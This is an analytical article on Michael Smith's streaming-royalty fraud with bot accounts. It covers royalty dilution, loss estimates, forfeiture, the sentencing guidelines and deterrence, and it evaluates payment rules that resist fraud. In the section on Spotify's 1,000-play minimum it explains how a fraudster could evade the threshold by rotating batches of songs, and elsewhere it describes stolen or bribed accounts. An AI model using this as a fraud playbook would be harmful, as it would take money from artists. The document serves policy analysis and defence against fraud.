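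Without the bot streams, the formula would have divided the same money among the remaining streams. Most of it would have gone to artists and rights holders "based on genuine consumption", as The Music Network puts it, but some would have gone to other fraudsters whom the platforms had not caught. Companies would have received much of the legitimate share. If a label keeps 80 per cent of a singer's recording royalties, a $10 reduction in those royalties costs the label $8 and the singer $2.

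### A pool with and without bots

Suppose real listeners on a small platform play 2 million streams in a month, and their fees put $10,000 into the pool. Bots then add 500,000 streams, using accounts whose fees add $200. The bots' share of streams is exaggerated to make the effect easier to see.

| Recipient | No bots | Platform pays for bot streams | Platform excludes bot streams but keeps the fees |
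|---|---|---|---|
| Star, 1,000,000 streams | $5,000.00 | $4,080.00 | $5,100.00 |
| Band, 100,000 streams | $500.00 | $408.00 | $510.00 |
| Newcomer, 1,000 streams | $5.00 | $4.08 | $5.10 |
| All other real artists, 899,000 streams | $4,495.00 | $3,667.92 | $4,584.90 |
| Bot operator, 500,000 streams | none | $2,040.00 | none |
| Whole pool | $10,000.00 | $10,200.00 | $10,200.00 |

When the platform pays for the bot streams, every real artist loses 18.4 per cent of their royalties, which is $920 for the star and 92 cents for the newcomer. The operator collects $2,040, but the other artists together lose only $1,840 because the bot accounts paid $200 into the pool. If the platform catches the bots and leaves their fees in the pool, the real artists earn 2 per cent more than they would have without the bots.

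The general rule is:

**loss to others = royalties paid on bot streams − bot accounts' fees that reached the pool**

Smith's lawyers could fairly have asked for this deduction. A starting point for estimating it is the $1.3 million he loaded onto debit cards for the bot accounts between 2020 and 2023. At $4 per account per month, as in the earlier family-plan example, this would have kept nearly 6,800 accounts open for four years, which is consistent with the several thousand accounts inferred from his stream totals.

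If about two-thirds of the $1.3 million reached the royalty pools, in line with Spotify's description of its payouts, Smith's accounts added about $870,000 to them. Subtracting this from the $8.09 million he must forfeit leaves a net transfer of about **$7.2 million** from other rights holders. If the whole $1.3 million had reached the pools, the transfer would have been $6.8 million. Subtracting the $870,000 from the indictment's figure of $10 million instead gives about $9.1 million.

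These estimates leave out Smith's spending on accounts before 2020 and in 2024, which would lower them, and the distributors' fees, which would raise them. But his subscriptions clearly covered only a small part of what he took out, about a tenth on the central estimate.

### How much each artist lost

Smith's lawyers called the losses "a drop in an ocean" in their sentencing letter and said no individual artist or songwriter had suffered meaningful financial harm, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). The Music Fights Fraud Alliance told the court that each of Smith's fraudulent streams had "diluted the value of every legitimate stream occurring during the same accounting period", Attack of the Fanboy reports.

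The alliance's sentence is correct within a single pool but too broad if read literally, because a bot stream in one pool does not affect a real stream in another. It is compatible with what the lawyers said about the cost to each person, because the alliance was describing a reduction that applied to everyone.

Nobody has published a count of the rights holders in the pools Smith drew on, so the counts in this table are assumptions. For each count, the table shows how much each rights holder would have lost if the $7.2 million over seven years were divided equally.

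| Rights holders | Loss to each | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $72.00 | about $10 |
| 1 million | $7.20 | about $1 |
| 10 million | $0.72 | about 10 cents |

The formula takes the same percentage from everyone in a pool, so those who earned more lost more. The losses averaged about $1 million a year, roughly one part in 20,000 of the recording industry's worldwide streaming revenue in 2024. At that rate, an artist who earned $20,000 a year from streaming lost about $1 a year.

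Losses could be higher than the worldwide average where Smith's streams were concentrated. In April 2023 his bots made 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music family plans, against 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's catalogue. If Swift had 1 per cent of the real streams on those plans, there would have been 930 million real streams, and Smith's would have made up 8 per cent of the combined total. A band that would otherwise have earned $300 from the plans that month would have lost about $24. If Swift's share was 2 per cent, the band would have lost about $44.

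This estimate assumes that YouTube Music paid for all the bot streams and divided its family-plan money as a single pool, neither of which is public. Still, it suggests that "a drop in an ocean" may understate Smith's effect on the pools where he was most active. Better figures may come from the US Copyright Office, which has launched an inquiry into fake streams and stolen royalties, according to *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud* (Houghton, 2026).

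The defence was probably right that Smith ruined nobody. Stealing $72,000 from each of a hundred people would do far more damage than stealing $7.20 from each of a million, though the total is the same. This reasonably counts in his favour when he is compared with someone who empties pensioners' savings accounts.

The theft of $7.2 million is serious because of its total and because other people can repeat it, even if hardly any victim could have found the loss on a royalty statement. If only the loss to each victim mattered, a thief could take any amount by finding enough victims. If a hundred people ran schemes the size of Smith's against the same million rights holders, each rights holder would lose $720, though each scheme would account for only $7.20 of that.

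Novaknown answers the defence differently, arguing that Smith deliberately spread the theft thinly so that no victim would notice, and that his emails prove it. The emails do not quite prove his intent, because they are about hiding his streams from the platforms. The royalty formula automatically spreads the loss among other artists, and would have done so even if he had put all the streams on one song.

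### Whether the platforms were victims too

At sentencing, Judge Koeltl said, "The victims are the artists." The U.S. Department of Justice also names the platforms, describing a scheme to defraud "music streaming platforms and musicians". Smith deceived the platforms, but if they took their usual third, they kept about $430,000 of the card money. They also had to pay to deliver billions of streams and investigate suspicious ones, but none of them has published those costs.

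The platforms paid out the $8 million mostly with money they would otherwise have paid to others. VICE's *North Carolina Man Must Pay Back the Millions He Acquired* nevertheless describes it as money Smith scammed from the platforms. Distributors may have profited if they took a percentage of his royalties and nobody reclaimed it.

McDonald said Smith robbed fans too. Subscribers paid the same fee and could hear the same music as before, so they lost no money directly. Pro-rata payment already sends much of a subscriber's fee to artists she never plays, though some subscribers might object to part of their money going to Smith.

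### Restitution and the forfeited money

The $8 million order against Smith is for forfeiture, which the indictment sought "to the United States". Restitution, a court order to repay the victims of a crime, would be separate. News reports often say that Smith must "pay back" the money. WFAE used that phrase without saying who would receive the money, and Cooke wrote that Smith had agreed to "return" it.

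Leong reports that Smith must also pay "thousands of dollars in restitution", but does not give an exact amount or a recipient. Other accounts of the sentence, including those by NDTV and Cooke, do not mention restitution. Leong's article is unreliable on other details of the case, so it is weak evidence that the judge ordered restitution. Even if the judge did, thousands of dollars would cover only a tiny part of the loss.

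Federal law normally requires restitution for fraud, but under 18 U.S.C. § 3663A a judge need not order it if there are so many victims that restitution is impracticable, or if calculating their losses would complicate or prolong sentencing too much. Both exceptions could apply here. A full calculation would require removing Smith's streams from every affected pool for about seven years and working out what each rights holder should have received. A judge can also postpone the decision for up to 90 days after sentencing, which would be until 4 January 2027, but no report says that Koeltl did so.

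Through a procedure called remission, the Justice Department may give forfeited money to victims who show that the crime cost them money. Under 28 C.F.R. Part 9, officials may refuse if the losses are too hard to calculate, or if there are so many victims and the payments are so small that distributing the money would be impractical. A songwriter seeking $7.20 would have trouble on both grounds, and would need streaming data that only the platforms and the MLC have.

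Paying the money through the organisations that divided the pools would be more practical. The MLC could recalculate the affected months without Smith's plays and send songwriters the difference, and platforms could do the same for recordings through labels and distributors. Adding the money to a current pool would be cheaper, but it would pay the artists who are popular now instead of those who lost money in, say, 2021. The Justice Department has not announced a plan to do either.

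The government also has to collect the money first. Smith told the court he hoped to work in audio production after prison to pay back the $8 million, which suggests he does not have it now. If he has spent or transferred the proceeds, the forfeiture law cited in the indictment lets the government take his other property up to the same value, but it can only take what he has.

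## The sentence and the arguments over it

Smith must surrender $8,091,843.64 as forfeiture, which IBTimes UK's *First Music Streaming Fraud Case* mistakenly called a fine in its headline. Forfeiture takes away what a crime brought in, while a fine is an extra punishment that a court can impose even on someone who made nothing. When Smith pleaded guilty, The Music Network reported that a Justice Department letter listed a possible fine of up to $250,000 separately from the forfeiture. Accounts of the sentence mention no such fine.

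The rest of the sentence is 18 months in prison followed by two years of supervised release, for which the maximum was three years. A probation officer will oversee Smith during his release, and the judge can send him back to prison if he breaks the court's conditions. Federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days off for each year of their sentence through good conduct, so he may serve a little over 15 months.

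Pulse Nigeria noted that reports of the sentence did not say when Smith must begin serving it. The reports also do not mention an appeal. A federal defendant normally has 14 days after the judgment to appeal, but Smith had little reason to, because his sentence was far shorter than the plea agreement had led him to expect.

The official announcement calls the case "super intelligence-assisted" because the Justice Department had told its staff to use that term for AI, according to a Reuters report cited by NDTV.

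### What the judge was asked to do

Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*, which draws on Music Business Worldwide, gives all three sentencing recommendations. The last column of the table compares the recommendations and the actual sentence with the bottom of the reported guideline range of 46 to 57 months.

| Who | Prison term | Compared with the bottom of the range |
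|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors | At least 46 months | Equal |
| US Probation Office | 24 months | 22 months below |
| Judge Koeltl | 18 months | 28 months below |
| Defence | None, only probation | 46 months below |

The Probation Office works for the court, not for either side. Its officers interview the defendant, investigate the crime and write a report for the judge before sentencing. In this case it recommended about half the prosecutors' minimum, so Koeltl was not the only one who thought the range was too high. His sentence was six months shorter than the office recommended.

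### From a loss to a range of months

The US Sentencing Guidelines give each offence a level from 1 to 43 and place each offender in one of six categories based on criminal record. A grid converts the level and category into a guideline range, the advisory span of months for the sentence. In fraud cases, the amount of money usually affects the level most.

Complex reported that the expected range under Smith's plea agreement was 46 to 57 months. In the November 2025 edition of the sentencing guidelines, which was in force at his sentencing, this is the range for level 23 and the lowest criminal-history category. The news reports do not give the steps that led to level 23, so the table reconstructs them in two possible ways.

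| Step | Without a victim increase | With a victim increase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level for a fraud with a maximum below 20 years | 6 | 6 |
| Loss above $3.5 million but not above $9.5 million | +18 | +18 |
| Sophisticated means | +2 | +2 |
| Ten or more victims | not applied | +2 |
| No criminal-history points | not applied | −2 |
| Accepting responsibility and pleading guilty in good time | −3 | −3 |
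| **Final level** | **23** | **23** |

"Sophisticated means" refers to especially complex or intricate conduct in carrying out or hiding a crime. Smith's invented households and disguised internet connections would fit. Anyone who bears part of the loss counts as a victim, so if the artists qualify, the increase for ten or more victims would be easy to justify. Smith may not have been eligible for the reduction for having no criminal-history points, because its exceptions include people who organised or led others in the crime.

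The guidelines define loss as the actual loss or the loss the offender intended, whichever is greater. If there was a loss but the court cannot reasonably determine it, the court can use the offender's gain instead. That rule suits a case where nobody has calculated what each musician lost.

The brackets are so wide that some disputes over the loss amount don't affect the sentencing range. Deducting the subscription fees that Smith's accounts paid into the royalty pools would reduce the loss to roughly $7.2 million but leave the offense level unchanged. The indictment's figure of more than $10 million falls in the next bracket and would have added two levels, raising the range to 57 to 71 months, which the five-year maximum would have cut to 57 to 60. If prosecutors accepted a figure lower than the indictment's as part of the plea deal, that concession reduced the bottom of the range by 11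 months.

Pleading guilty to the lesser conspiracy charge probably helped Smith too. Fraud offences with a 20-year maximum start at offence level 7 instead of 6, and one more level would have given him a sentencing range of 51 to 63 months.

The increase under the loss table depends on the total loss, not on how many victims share it. Taking $8 million from a million musicians adds the same 18 levels as taking it from one company. Other provisions add levels when victims suffer substantial financial hardship, but none subtracts levels when each victim loses only a few dollars. Smith's lawyers therefore had to wait until the next stage, when the judge decides whether to follow the range, to argue that each artist suffered little harm.

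### Why a judge may go below the range

The guidelines were binding until the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005). A judge must still calculate the range correctly and consider it, but the final decision rests on 18 U.S.C. § 3553(a), which requires a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve the purposes of punishment. Those purposes include reflecting the seriousness of the crime, deterring other people and protecting the public. The judge must also consider the offender's history and avoid unwarranted differences between the sentences of similar offenders.

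A judge who goes below the guideline range has to explain why, but does not need extraordinary circumstances. The Supreme Court settled this in *Gall v. United States* (2007), when it upheld probation for a man who had briefly sold ecstasy as a student, left the conspiracy and built an honest business. His guideline range was 30 to 37 months in prison.

Judges have a particular reason to depart from the range in fraud cases, because the loss table can outweigh everything else about the offender and the crime. In 2012 Jed Rakoff, a judge on the same Manhattan court, sentenced the former Goldman Sachs director Rajat Gupta to two years for insider trading, although the guidelines recommended at least six and a half. Rakoff objected that the guidelines gave enormous weight to the amount of money and very little to the rest of the case. In Smith's case, the money added 18 levels. The guidelines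 set a minimum of level 12, before reductions, for any fraud by sophisticated means, so without that increase he would have ended at level 8 or 10, with a recommended sentence of no more than 12 months.

### What the two sides argued

Prosecutors emphasised how long the scheme lasted. In court, Nicholas Chiuchiolo called it "a serious crime that lasted for many years", Cooke reports. The loss table does not account for duration, so stealing $8 million in an afternoon produces the same level as stealing it over seven years. But a long fraud gives the offender many more chances to stop. The two sides disagreed about when Smith realised he was doing wrong, but even on the defence's account, most of the scheme took place after that point. It continued for about six years after a distributor first asked him about streaming abuse.

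Chiuchiolo also told the judge that Smith had lied when streaming services questioned him. The lies made it harder to see the case as a business experiment that got out of hand, since he could have admitted what he was doing or quietly closed the accounts each time he was questioned. Smith did not dispute the lying at the hearing, and he apologised for it.

Smith apologised in court, saying he had run a "perverse business model" and had "made a mess of what was an honourable life", according to MusicRadar. He also said he would accept whatever punishment the court imposed. But his lawyers claimed that he did not at first intend to commit a crime, which prosecutors disputed. That claim weakens his apology because it presents the start of the fraud as an honest mistake, and so admits less wrongdoing.

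Smith had already received credit under the guidelines for pleading guilty. Without the three-level reduction in the reconstruction, his range would have started at 63 months, above the legal maximum of 60, which would have become the recommended sentence. A judge who gives further credit for remorse is to some extent counting it twice. Judges may do this, and it can be reasonable when the defendant has done more than sign a plea agreement, but it is hard to tell from a speech at sentencing how much more he has done.

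Several of Smith's associates wrote to the court on his behalf. RZA, who had worked with him on the television show *One Shot*, wrote that "Mike has always acted honestly with me" and with the artists and business partners they had worked with. The letter is decent evidence of how Smith treated people he knew, but much weaker evidence of how he treated companies he dealt with by email, since someone can be honest with friends and still lie to a streaming platform. Smith's prison sentence was 28 months shorter than prosecutors wanted, and the letters may have contributed to the difference, so MusicRadar went too far in writing that RZA's plea was "to no avail".

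The defence also said that Smith had a job offer in audio production, which would help him pay the forfeiture, but his wages would probably cover little of it. If he earned $100,000 a year and handed over every dollar, he would need about 81 years to pay $8.09 million. Eighteen months in prison would cost the government $150,000 of those payments, or less than 2 per cent of the debt. The job offer is a better reason to think he will stay out of trouble, since people with steady work tend to reoffend less. But letting a defendant avoid prison because he has good prospects raises a fairness problem, since someone who stole far less and had no job offer would be imprisoned.

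Finally, Smith's lawyers argued that the "enormous media attention" to his conviction would deter others even if he did not go to prison. Prosecutors replied that if the public was watching, a lenient sentence would suggest that "streaming fraud will not result in meaningful punishment".

Prosecutors have the stronger argument here, because publicity spreads news of the sentence as well as the conviction. If Smith had received probation, potential fraudsters would have learned from the coverage that a seven-year scheme worth $8 million could end without prison. The prosecutors' argument supports a prison sentence long enough for people to take seriously, but it does not show why that had to be 46 months when 18 might be enough.

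### What Judge Koeltl said

Brush (2026) covered the sentencing in *Musician Gets 18 Mos. For $8M AI-Streaming 'Bot Farm' Scam* for the legal news service Law360, which Cooke cites in an account of the hearing. Koeltl called the fraud "extremely serious", noted how long it had lasted, and said that "the defendant orchestrated a scheme to steal millions of dollars of musical royalties".

These remarks explain why he refused probation. "Orchestrated" puts Smith at the centre of the scheme, although other people had supplied the songs and helped with the accounts. He also chose the word "steal" even though the defence had presented the harm as negligible. The remarks and his statement that the artists were the victims suggest that he accepted the prosecutors' view of the crime.

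News accounts of the hearing do not quote the judge's reasons for sentencing Smith to 18 months, which was 28 months below the guideline range. He may have given weight to Smith's remorse, the small loss per artist or the Probation Office's recommendation, or he may have thought that the loss table exaggerated the seriousness of the crime. The sentence therefore does not show that he accepted any particular defence argument.

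### How the sentence compares

No other American had been convicted of streaming fraud, so the judge had no close US precedent. There was one in Denmark, where a court convicted the man behind the 689-track scheme in 2024, six months before Smith's arrest, according to CMU. The court sentenced him to 18 months, and the Danish High Court raised the sentence to 24 months in 2025.

The Danish scheme was much cruder than Smith's. Hypebot's *In 1 Week, This Bot Farm Generated 5.5M Fake Streams* reports that the man had only 69 accounts, 20 of which produced most of his streams. In a single week he played 244 tracks 5.5 million times, or more than 3,200 times per track per day. Even if those 20 accounts produced only half of the plays, each averaged almost 20,000 a day, compared with the 636 Smith planned for each of his accounts. That is one play every four and a half seconds, so if every play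 lasted the 30 seconds needed to count as a stream, each account must have played several tracks at once.

At one point the fake streams made the Danish man the 46th highest-earning musician in the country. He had created most of the music, but 37 tracks were altered versions of Danish folk songs. He collected about 2 million kroner, or $290,000, roughly one twenty-eighth of what Smith must forfeit. But his first sentence was as long as Smith's, and his final sentence was six months longer.

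| Offender | Sentence | Money | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Smith | Manhattan, 2026 | $8.1 million in proceeds | 18 months |
| Danish streaming fraudster | Denmark, 2024, raised in 2025 | $290,000 in royalties | 18 months, then 24 |
| Carl Erik Rinsch | Manhattan, 2026 | $11 million taken | 30 months |
| Jose Teran | Arizona, 2023 | $23 million in losses | 70 months |

Comparing prison terms across countries is risky, because countries differ in how readily courts suspend part of a sentence and in when prisons release people. Sentences also do not usually rise in proportion to the money. Under the American guidelines, a loss of $290,000 would add 12 levels instead of 18, and the range would be 24 to 30 months if the other steps in the simpler reconstruction stayed the same. The Danish appeal court's sentence was about what the guidelines would recommend for a fraud of that size,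 while Smith's was below that range even though his fraud was 28 times as large.

Rinsch, a film director, is a useful comparison because he was sentenced in the same courthouse less than four months before Smith. He took $11 million from a video streaming service for a science-fiction series and laundered the money, according to IRS's *Los Angeles director and writer sentenced to prison* (2026). Rakoff gave him 30 months. Rinsch went to trial, so he could not expect the credit Smith received for pleading guilty. He was also convicted of money laundering, a charge that prosecutors dropped against Smith. Those differences could account for much of the extra year.

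Teran's case is more like Smith's because Teran also took royalties that belonged to musicians. But he claimed the rights to songs that other people had written, and the loss was nearly three times as large. These cases make Smith's sentence look lenient, though not unusually so for a Manhattan fraud case.

### Whether it will deter anyone

The Music Fights Fraud Alliance told the court that people commit streaming fraud partly because of a "perceived lack of a legal risk". The alliance represents companies that lose money or reputation to such fraud, so it had an interest in a severe sentence. What fraudsters believe is also hard to measure. But they had good reason to think the legal risk was low. Before Smith's case, a fraudster in the United States could see distributors closing accounts and platforms withholding royalties, but nobody going to prison.

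Smith's history fits the claim. After the music companies repeatedly challenged him, he had good reason to expect detection but little reason to expect arrest, and he continued the scheme.

Criminologists have studied for decades whether the chance of punishment or its severity does more to prevent crime. The simplest model, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, multiplies the two together. Suppose a fraudster has a 1 per cent chance of being convicted:

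- With an 18-month sentence, the expected punishment is about 5.5 days in prison.
- With a 46-month sentence, it is about 14 days.
- With an 18-month sentence and a 10 per cent chance of conviction, it is about 55 days.

In this example, the sentence prosecutors wanted would have added less than nine days to the expected punishment, while catching ten times as many fraudsters would add nearly 50 days. The percentages are invented, but when very few offenders are caught, the chance of conviction can increase much more than the length of the sentence can.

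Research suggests that certainty matters even more than this model implies. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in 2013 and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more effectively than severe punishment, and that lengthening already long sentences adds little deterrence. One likely reason is that people give less weight to distant events. The last months of a 46-month sentence are years away, even for someone who expects to be arrested tomorrow. Smith's sentencing hearing came more than eight years after his distributor first warned him.

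Prison may not do much to change the people sent there either. In a 1995 study, David Weisburd and colleagues followed people convicted of white-collar crimes in American federal courts for about a decade and found that those who had gone to prison were about as likely to reoffend as similar offenders who had not. This supports the defence's view that Smith did not need prison to keep him from reoffending, but the study did not measure the effect of prison on other people.

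There is a case for severe sentences in streaming fraud. Much of the research on deterrence concerns violence, theft and drugs, and many of those offenders act on impulse. Smith emailed himself a calculation of his expected income, and someone who plans a crime that carefully may well consider the likely sentence. For such a person, the difference between probation and prison probably matters more than that between 18 and 46 months. This would explain why the industry seemed satisfied with a much shorter sentence than prosecutors had requested. The Recording Industry Association of America thanked the court for recognising the significance of the conduct. The international record-industry body IFPI said the sentence signalled severe consequences for streaming fraud, according to Your EDM's *US Musician Jailed for 18 Months Over $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud* (2026).

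A calculating fraudster would also consider whether he could keep the money. If Smith had been able to keep all $8.09 million, he would have made about $450,000 for each month of his sentence, and about $176,000 a month even with a 46-month sentence. The forfeiture order is meant to take away that profit, but it deters people only to the extent that they expect the government to find the money.

One conviction raises the perceived risk of punishment from almost nothing, but it is not clear how long the effect will last without more convictions. MusicRadar's *Although the songs and listeners were fake* argues that most such fraudsters escape punishment because federal agencies have limited resources and many offenders live abroad. This is a journalist's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the small number of convictions. Pye, the artist manager, calls prosecutions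 like Smith's necessary in Hypebot, but objects that they deal only with individual offenders and leave in place the payment system that makes the fraud profitable.

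## Payment rules and penalties that reduce the profit

In his October 2017 email, Smith expected each bot account to play 636 songs a day at half a cent each. That comes to $3.18 a day, or about $95 in a 30-day month. In the earlier example of a $24 family plan, each of the six accounts costs $4, so an account returns almost 24 times its price. At the lower rate of three-tenths of a cent per stream that Smith's later email implies, the account would still have earned back its $4 in just over two days. Real accounts could cost less. Apple raised its music prices for the first time in October 2022, according to Fortune's *For the first time ever, Apple has raised prices for its TV+* (2022). Even then, its US family plan cost $16.99 a month, or $2.83 for each of six people.

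A platform can reduce the profit from streaming fraud by dividing the money differently or by charging penalties for fraud it catches. Banning or labeling AI-generated music does neither, and bots can still play human-made songs.

### The same account under user-centric payment

User-centric payment divides each subscriber's fee among only the artists that subscriber played. Each of Smith's bot accounts played only his songs, so he would receive all the royalties from its $4 monthly fee and none from other subscribers' fees. Platforms pay out about 65 to 70 per cent of their revenue, according to *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025), so he would get back $2.60 to $2.80 and lose at least $1.20 a month on each account, whether it played one song or 19,000. The 1,040 accounts in his 2017 email would have lost him over $1,200 a month instead of bringing in $99,216.

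Pye favours user-centric payment for this reason, but notes that only some smaller platforms have tried it. SoundCloud uses a version called Fan-Powered Royalties, described in Music Business Worldwide's *As SoundCloud overhauls its creator subscription model*.

Mixing pro-rata and user-centric payment would give much less protection, because the pro-rata return is so large that even a small share of it would make Smith's account profitable. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2023) makes a theoretical case for a family of compromises between the two methods. If a platform divided 98 per cent of its royalties by the user-centric method and 2 per cent pro rata, Smith's account would earn about $2.60 from the first part and $1.90 from the second, which together exceed its $4 cost.

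Switching completely to user-centric payment would also shift income among honest musicians, from those whose fans play music all day to those whose fans play little. Deezer's *Artist Centric Payment Model (ACPS)* presents this as a correction, because pro-rata payment favours popular genres over local and niche ones. The Centre national de la musique estimated in 2021 that user-centric payment would raise royalties for classical music by about a quarter and cut those for rap by about a fifth. Rappers who had no part in the fraud could reasonably object to losing that much income to stop it.

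### A formal test for payment rules

Ghosh and colleagues begin their paper with Smith's case and ask which payment rules would make such a scheme unprofitable even if nobody detected it. In their model, every user pays a fee of 1, and the platform keeps a fixed fraction and pays the rest to artists. A payment rule determines how much each artist receives based on how many times each user played each artist.

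The rule cannot distinguish real users or artists from fake ones, so it has to treat all users alike and all artists alike. It also pays nothing to an artist nobody played. Without this requirement, a platform could defeat bots by paying every artist the same amount regardless of listening.

The main condition is fraud-proofness. For any group of artists and any number of fake accounts:

**royalties with the fake accounts − royalties without them ≤ fees paid for the fake accounts**

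Checking this for one fake account at a time is enough. If no added account can raise the group's royalties by more than its fee, a thousand accounts added one after another cannot raise them by more than their total fees.

Two other conditions cover different kinds of manipulation:

- Bribery-proofness applies the same limit to existing users. If someone changes what 10 users play, no group of artists can gain more than 10 fees.
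- Sybil-proofness means that artists cannot gain by splitting into more names or merging, as long as each user plays the group as much as before. The strong version requires this even if plays move from one user to another, provided the totals stay the same.

Bribery-proofness limits what artists can gain together from a change in one user's listening. It strengthens an earlier condition from Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, which limited only what any one artist could gain. The earlier condition would have been weak protection against Smith, who had thousands of artist names and could have made a small gain on each.

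The paper also tests two ideas of fairness. Engagement monotonicity requires that an artist's pay not fall when that artist gets more plays and nobody else does. Pigou-Dalton consistency requires that an artist's pay not fall when the same number of plays is spread more evenly among listeners.

| Condition | Pro-rata | User-centric | Equal split | ScaledUserProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud-proofness | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
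| Bribery-proofness | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sybil-proofness | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strong Sybil-proofness | Yes | No | No | No |
| Engagement monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pigou-Dalton consistency | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Pro-rata payment fails the first test. In the earlier example of a platform with 1,000 subscribers, one extra account cost $15 and brought in $195.

The equal-split rule divides a subscriber's fee equally among all the artists she played, regardless of how often she played each. It stops fake accounts from making a profit but rewards inventing more artists. If a subscriber plays one real singer and one of Smith's invented artists, each gets half of her fee. If Smith persuades her to play nine of his artists once each alongside the real singer, his artists get nine-tenths.

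Among payment rules that treat all artists alike, only pro-rata satisfies strong Sybil-proofness. This condition makes royalties depend only on total plays, regardless of which users they come from, so a platform cannot have both strong Sybil-proofness and fraud-proofness.

### A rule between the two

Ghosh and colleagues propose a rule called ScaledUserProp, which limits heavy listeners' influence without giving every subscriber equal weight. Each subscriber's contribution to royalties rises with the number of songs they play, up to the full subscription fee. The platform sets the rate per stream so that the contributions add up to the usual royalty pool, then divides each contribution among the artists that subscriber played. In effect, the platform takes a larger commission from people who listen less.

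Three subscribers each pay $15 to a platform that pays out two-thirds of that money. The table shows how much each subscriber's chosen artists receive.

| Streams in the month | Pro-rata | User-centric | ScaledUserProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $2 | $10 | $5 |
| 400 | $4 | $10 | $10 |
| 2,400 | $24 | $10 | $15 |

If the third subscriber is a bot account, its owner makes $9 under pro-rata payment, loses $5 under user-centric payment and breaks even under ScaledUserProp. Breaking even meets the formal definition of fraud-proofness, and a distributor's fee would turn it into a loss. But other artists can still lose money under ScaledUserProp, because the other two subscribers' artists share $15 instead of the $20 they would have shared without the bot. A person who wanted bot streams for publicity could therefore get them almost free at other musicians' expense.

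The researchers tested how evenly the fraud-proof rules pay per stream by comparing what the best-paid and worst-paid artists earned per stream with what pro-rata payment would have given them. One set of experiments used the listening histories of about 583,000 people, covering 439,000 artists and 27 billion plays. The other generated 10,000 artificial users and 1,000 artists, with each user playing between 1 and 100 artists, and repeated the process 100 times.

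On the real data, ScaledUserProp came closest to equal pay, especially when the platform kept a substantial share of revenue, and equal split was furthest from it. On the artificial data, user-centric payment and equal split gave nearly identical results. The researchers attribute this partly to how they generated the data, which did not reflect that some artists attract mostly heavy listeners and others mostly occasional ones.

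These experiments measured fairness, while the paper establishes resistance to bots by proof. They took equal pay per stream as the standard of fairness, which pro-rata payment meets by definition. Someone who thinks a subscriber's money should go to her favourite artists would choose a different standard. The paper also proves that a fraud-proof rule cannot limit how far pay per stream differs between artists, so some inequality is unavoidable under such a rule.

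To study detection under pro-rata payment, the researchers define the suspicious profit of a group of artists as the most the group could have gained from some set of accounts, after subtracting the fees. Finding a small group with a high suspicious profit is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This is only a limited obstacle in practice, because platforms do not need to solve every case and can use information that the model leaves out, such as payment cards and internet addresses.

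### Accounts the fraudster does not pay for

All these guarantees compare royalties with subscription fees, so they weaken when the fraudster does not pay the fee. One example is free listening, which Ghosh and colleagues leave for later work. Under user-centric payment, a free account would still be profitable, but the profit would be limited to the advertising revenue from that account.

Fraudsters can also use stolen accounts. IMPALA lists hacking existing accounts among the ways to produce artificial streams. Suppose a real subscriber plays 600 songs a month and $10 of her fee goes to rights holders. A thief uses her account to add 5,400 plays of his own songs. User-centric payment would give him nine-tenths of her royalties, or $9. Pro-rata payment would give him $27 at half a cent per stream.

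The thief makes less under user-centric payment, but the whole $9 comes from the artists this subscriber listens to, while pro-rata payment spreads the loss among everyone in the pool. A little-known band with 50 paying fans could lose much of its income if thieves hijacked 20 of those fans' accounts.

Bribery causes a similar problem. The formal condition assumes that the briber pays the user's whole subscription, as a streaming farm might. But a subscriber who already pays for her own account might accept $2 to leave an album playing overnight, which could earn the briber almost $10 under user-centric payment.

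### Spotify's minimum of 1,000 plays

The large platforms have mostly kept pro-rata payment and added exceptions to it. Since April 2024, a track on Spotify has earned recording royalties only if it had at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months, according to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*. The track also needs a minimum number of different listeners. Spotify does not disclose that number, but VUT, the German association of independent music companies, says it is 50.

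Spotify says the rule discourages schemes that earn small amounts on each of hundreds or thousands of recordings. Smith's scheme worked this way, and it seems the rule would have stopped it. If he had spread his 2017 capacity evenly over 300,000 songs, each would have had about 805 plays a year and earned no recording royalties.

Smith could easily have adapted, though. A track that reaches the minimum earns royalties on all its streams in that month. He could have played about 19,800 songs 1,000 times each in one month, then switched to another batch the next, using nearly 240,000 songs in a year. Each song would have had 33 plays a day during its month, which is unlikely to stand out. His more than a thousand accounts could easily have supplied 50 "listeners" for each song.

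At his later volume, he would not have needed even this. At the pace his bots reached on YouTube Music family plans in April 2023, 300,000 songs would have averaged more than 3,200 plays each per year. The minimum also doesn't affect royalties on compositions, so he could have kept collecting those on songs below it.

Honest musicians with small audiences lose money. iMusician estimates that a track just below the minimum loses about €4 a year, at €0.004 per stream. A band with 12 songs at 900 plays each would lose about €43. Spotify replies that tracks below the minimum earned an average of three cents a month, which often never reached the artist because of distributors' fees and withdrawal limits. The company gives the money, tens of millions of dollars a year, to the tracks above the minimum, which each earn about 0.5 per cent more. This transfer from small artists to larger ones is questionable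 because the rule has so little effect on a careful fraudster.

### Deezer's limit on heavy listeners

Deezer counts at most 1,000 streams a month per user when it divides royalties, while the average user plays 600. Complete Music Update's *Deezer is reworking the way it allocates royalties again* (2025) explains that the limit reduces the weight of every play on an account that exceeds it. If a subscriber plays 2,000 songs in a month, each counts as half a stream. Deezer introduced its current royalty system for recordings in 2023, and the French collecting society SACEM agreed to extend it to compositions in France from January 2025.

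Deezer applies this limit to accounts, not tracks, so it is much harder to evade by spreading plays across many songs. The 19,080 plays a month that Smith planned for each account would count as 1,000, however many songs he used. At half a cent per stream, each account would bring in $5 a month instead of $95.

Each account would still have made a profit of $1 a month, earning $5 and costing $4. But to earn the $99,216 a month that he projected in 2017, Smith would have needed about 19,800 accounts instead of 1,040. He would have paid about $79,400 of that income in account fees, leaving less than $20,000 a month for the work of creating and hiding the accounts.

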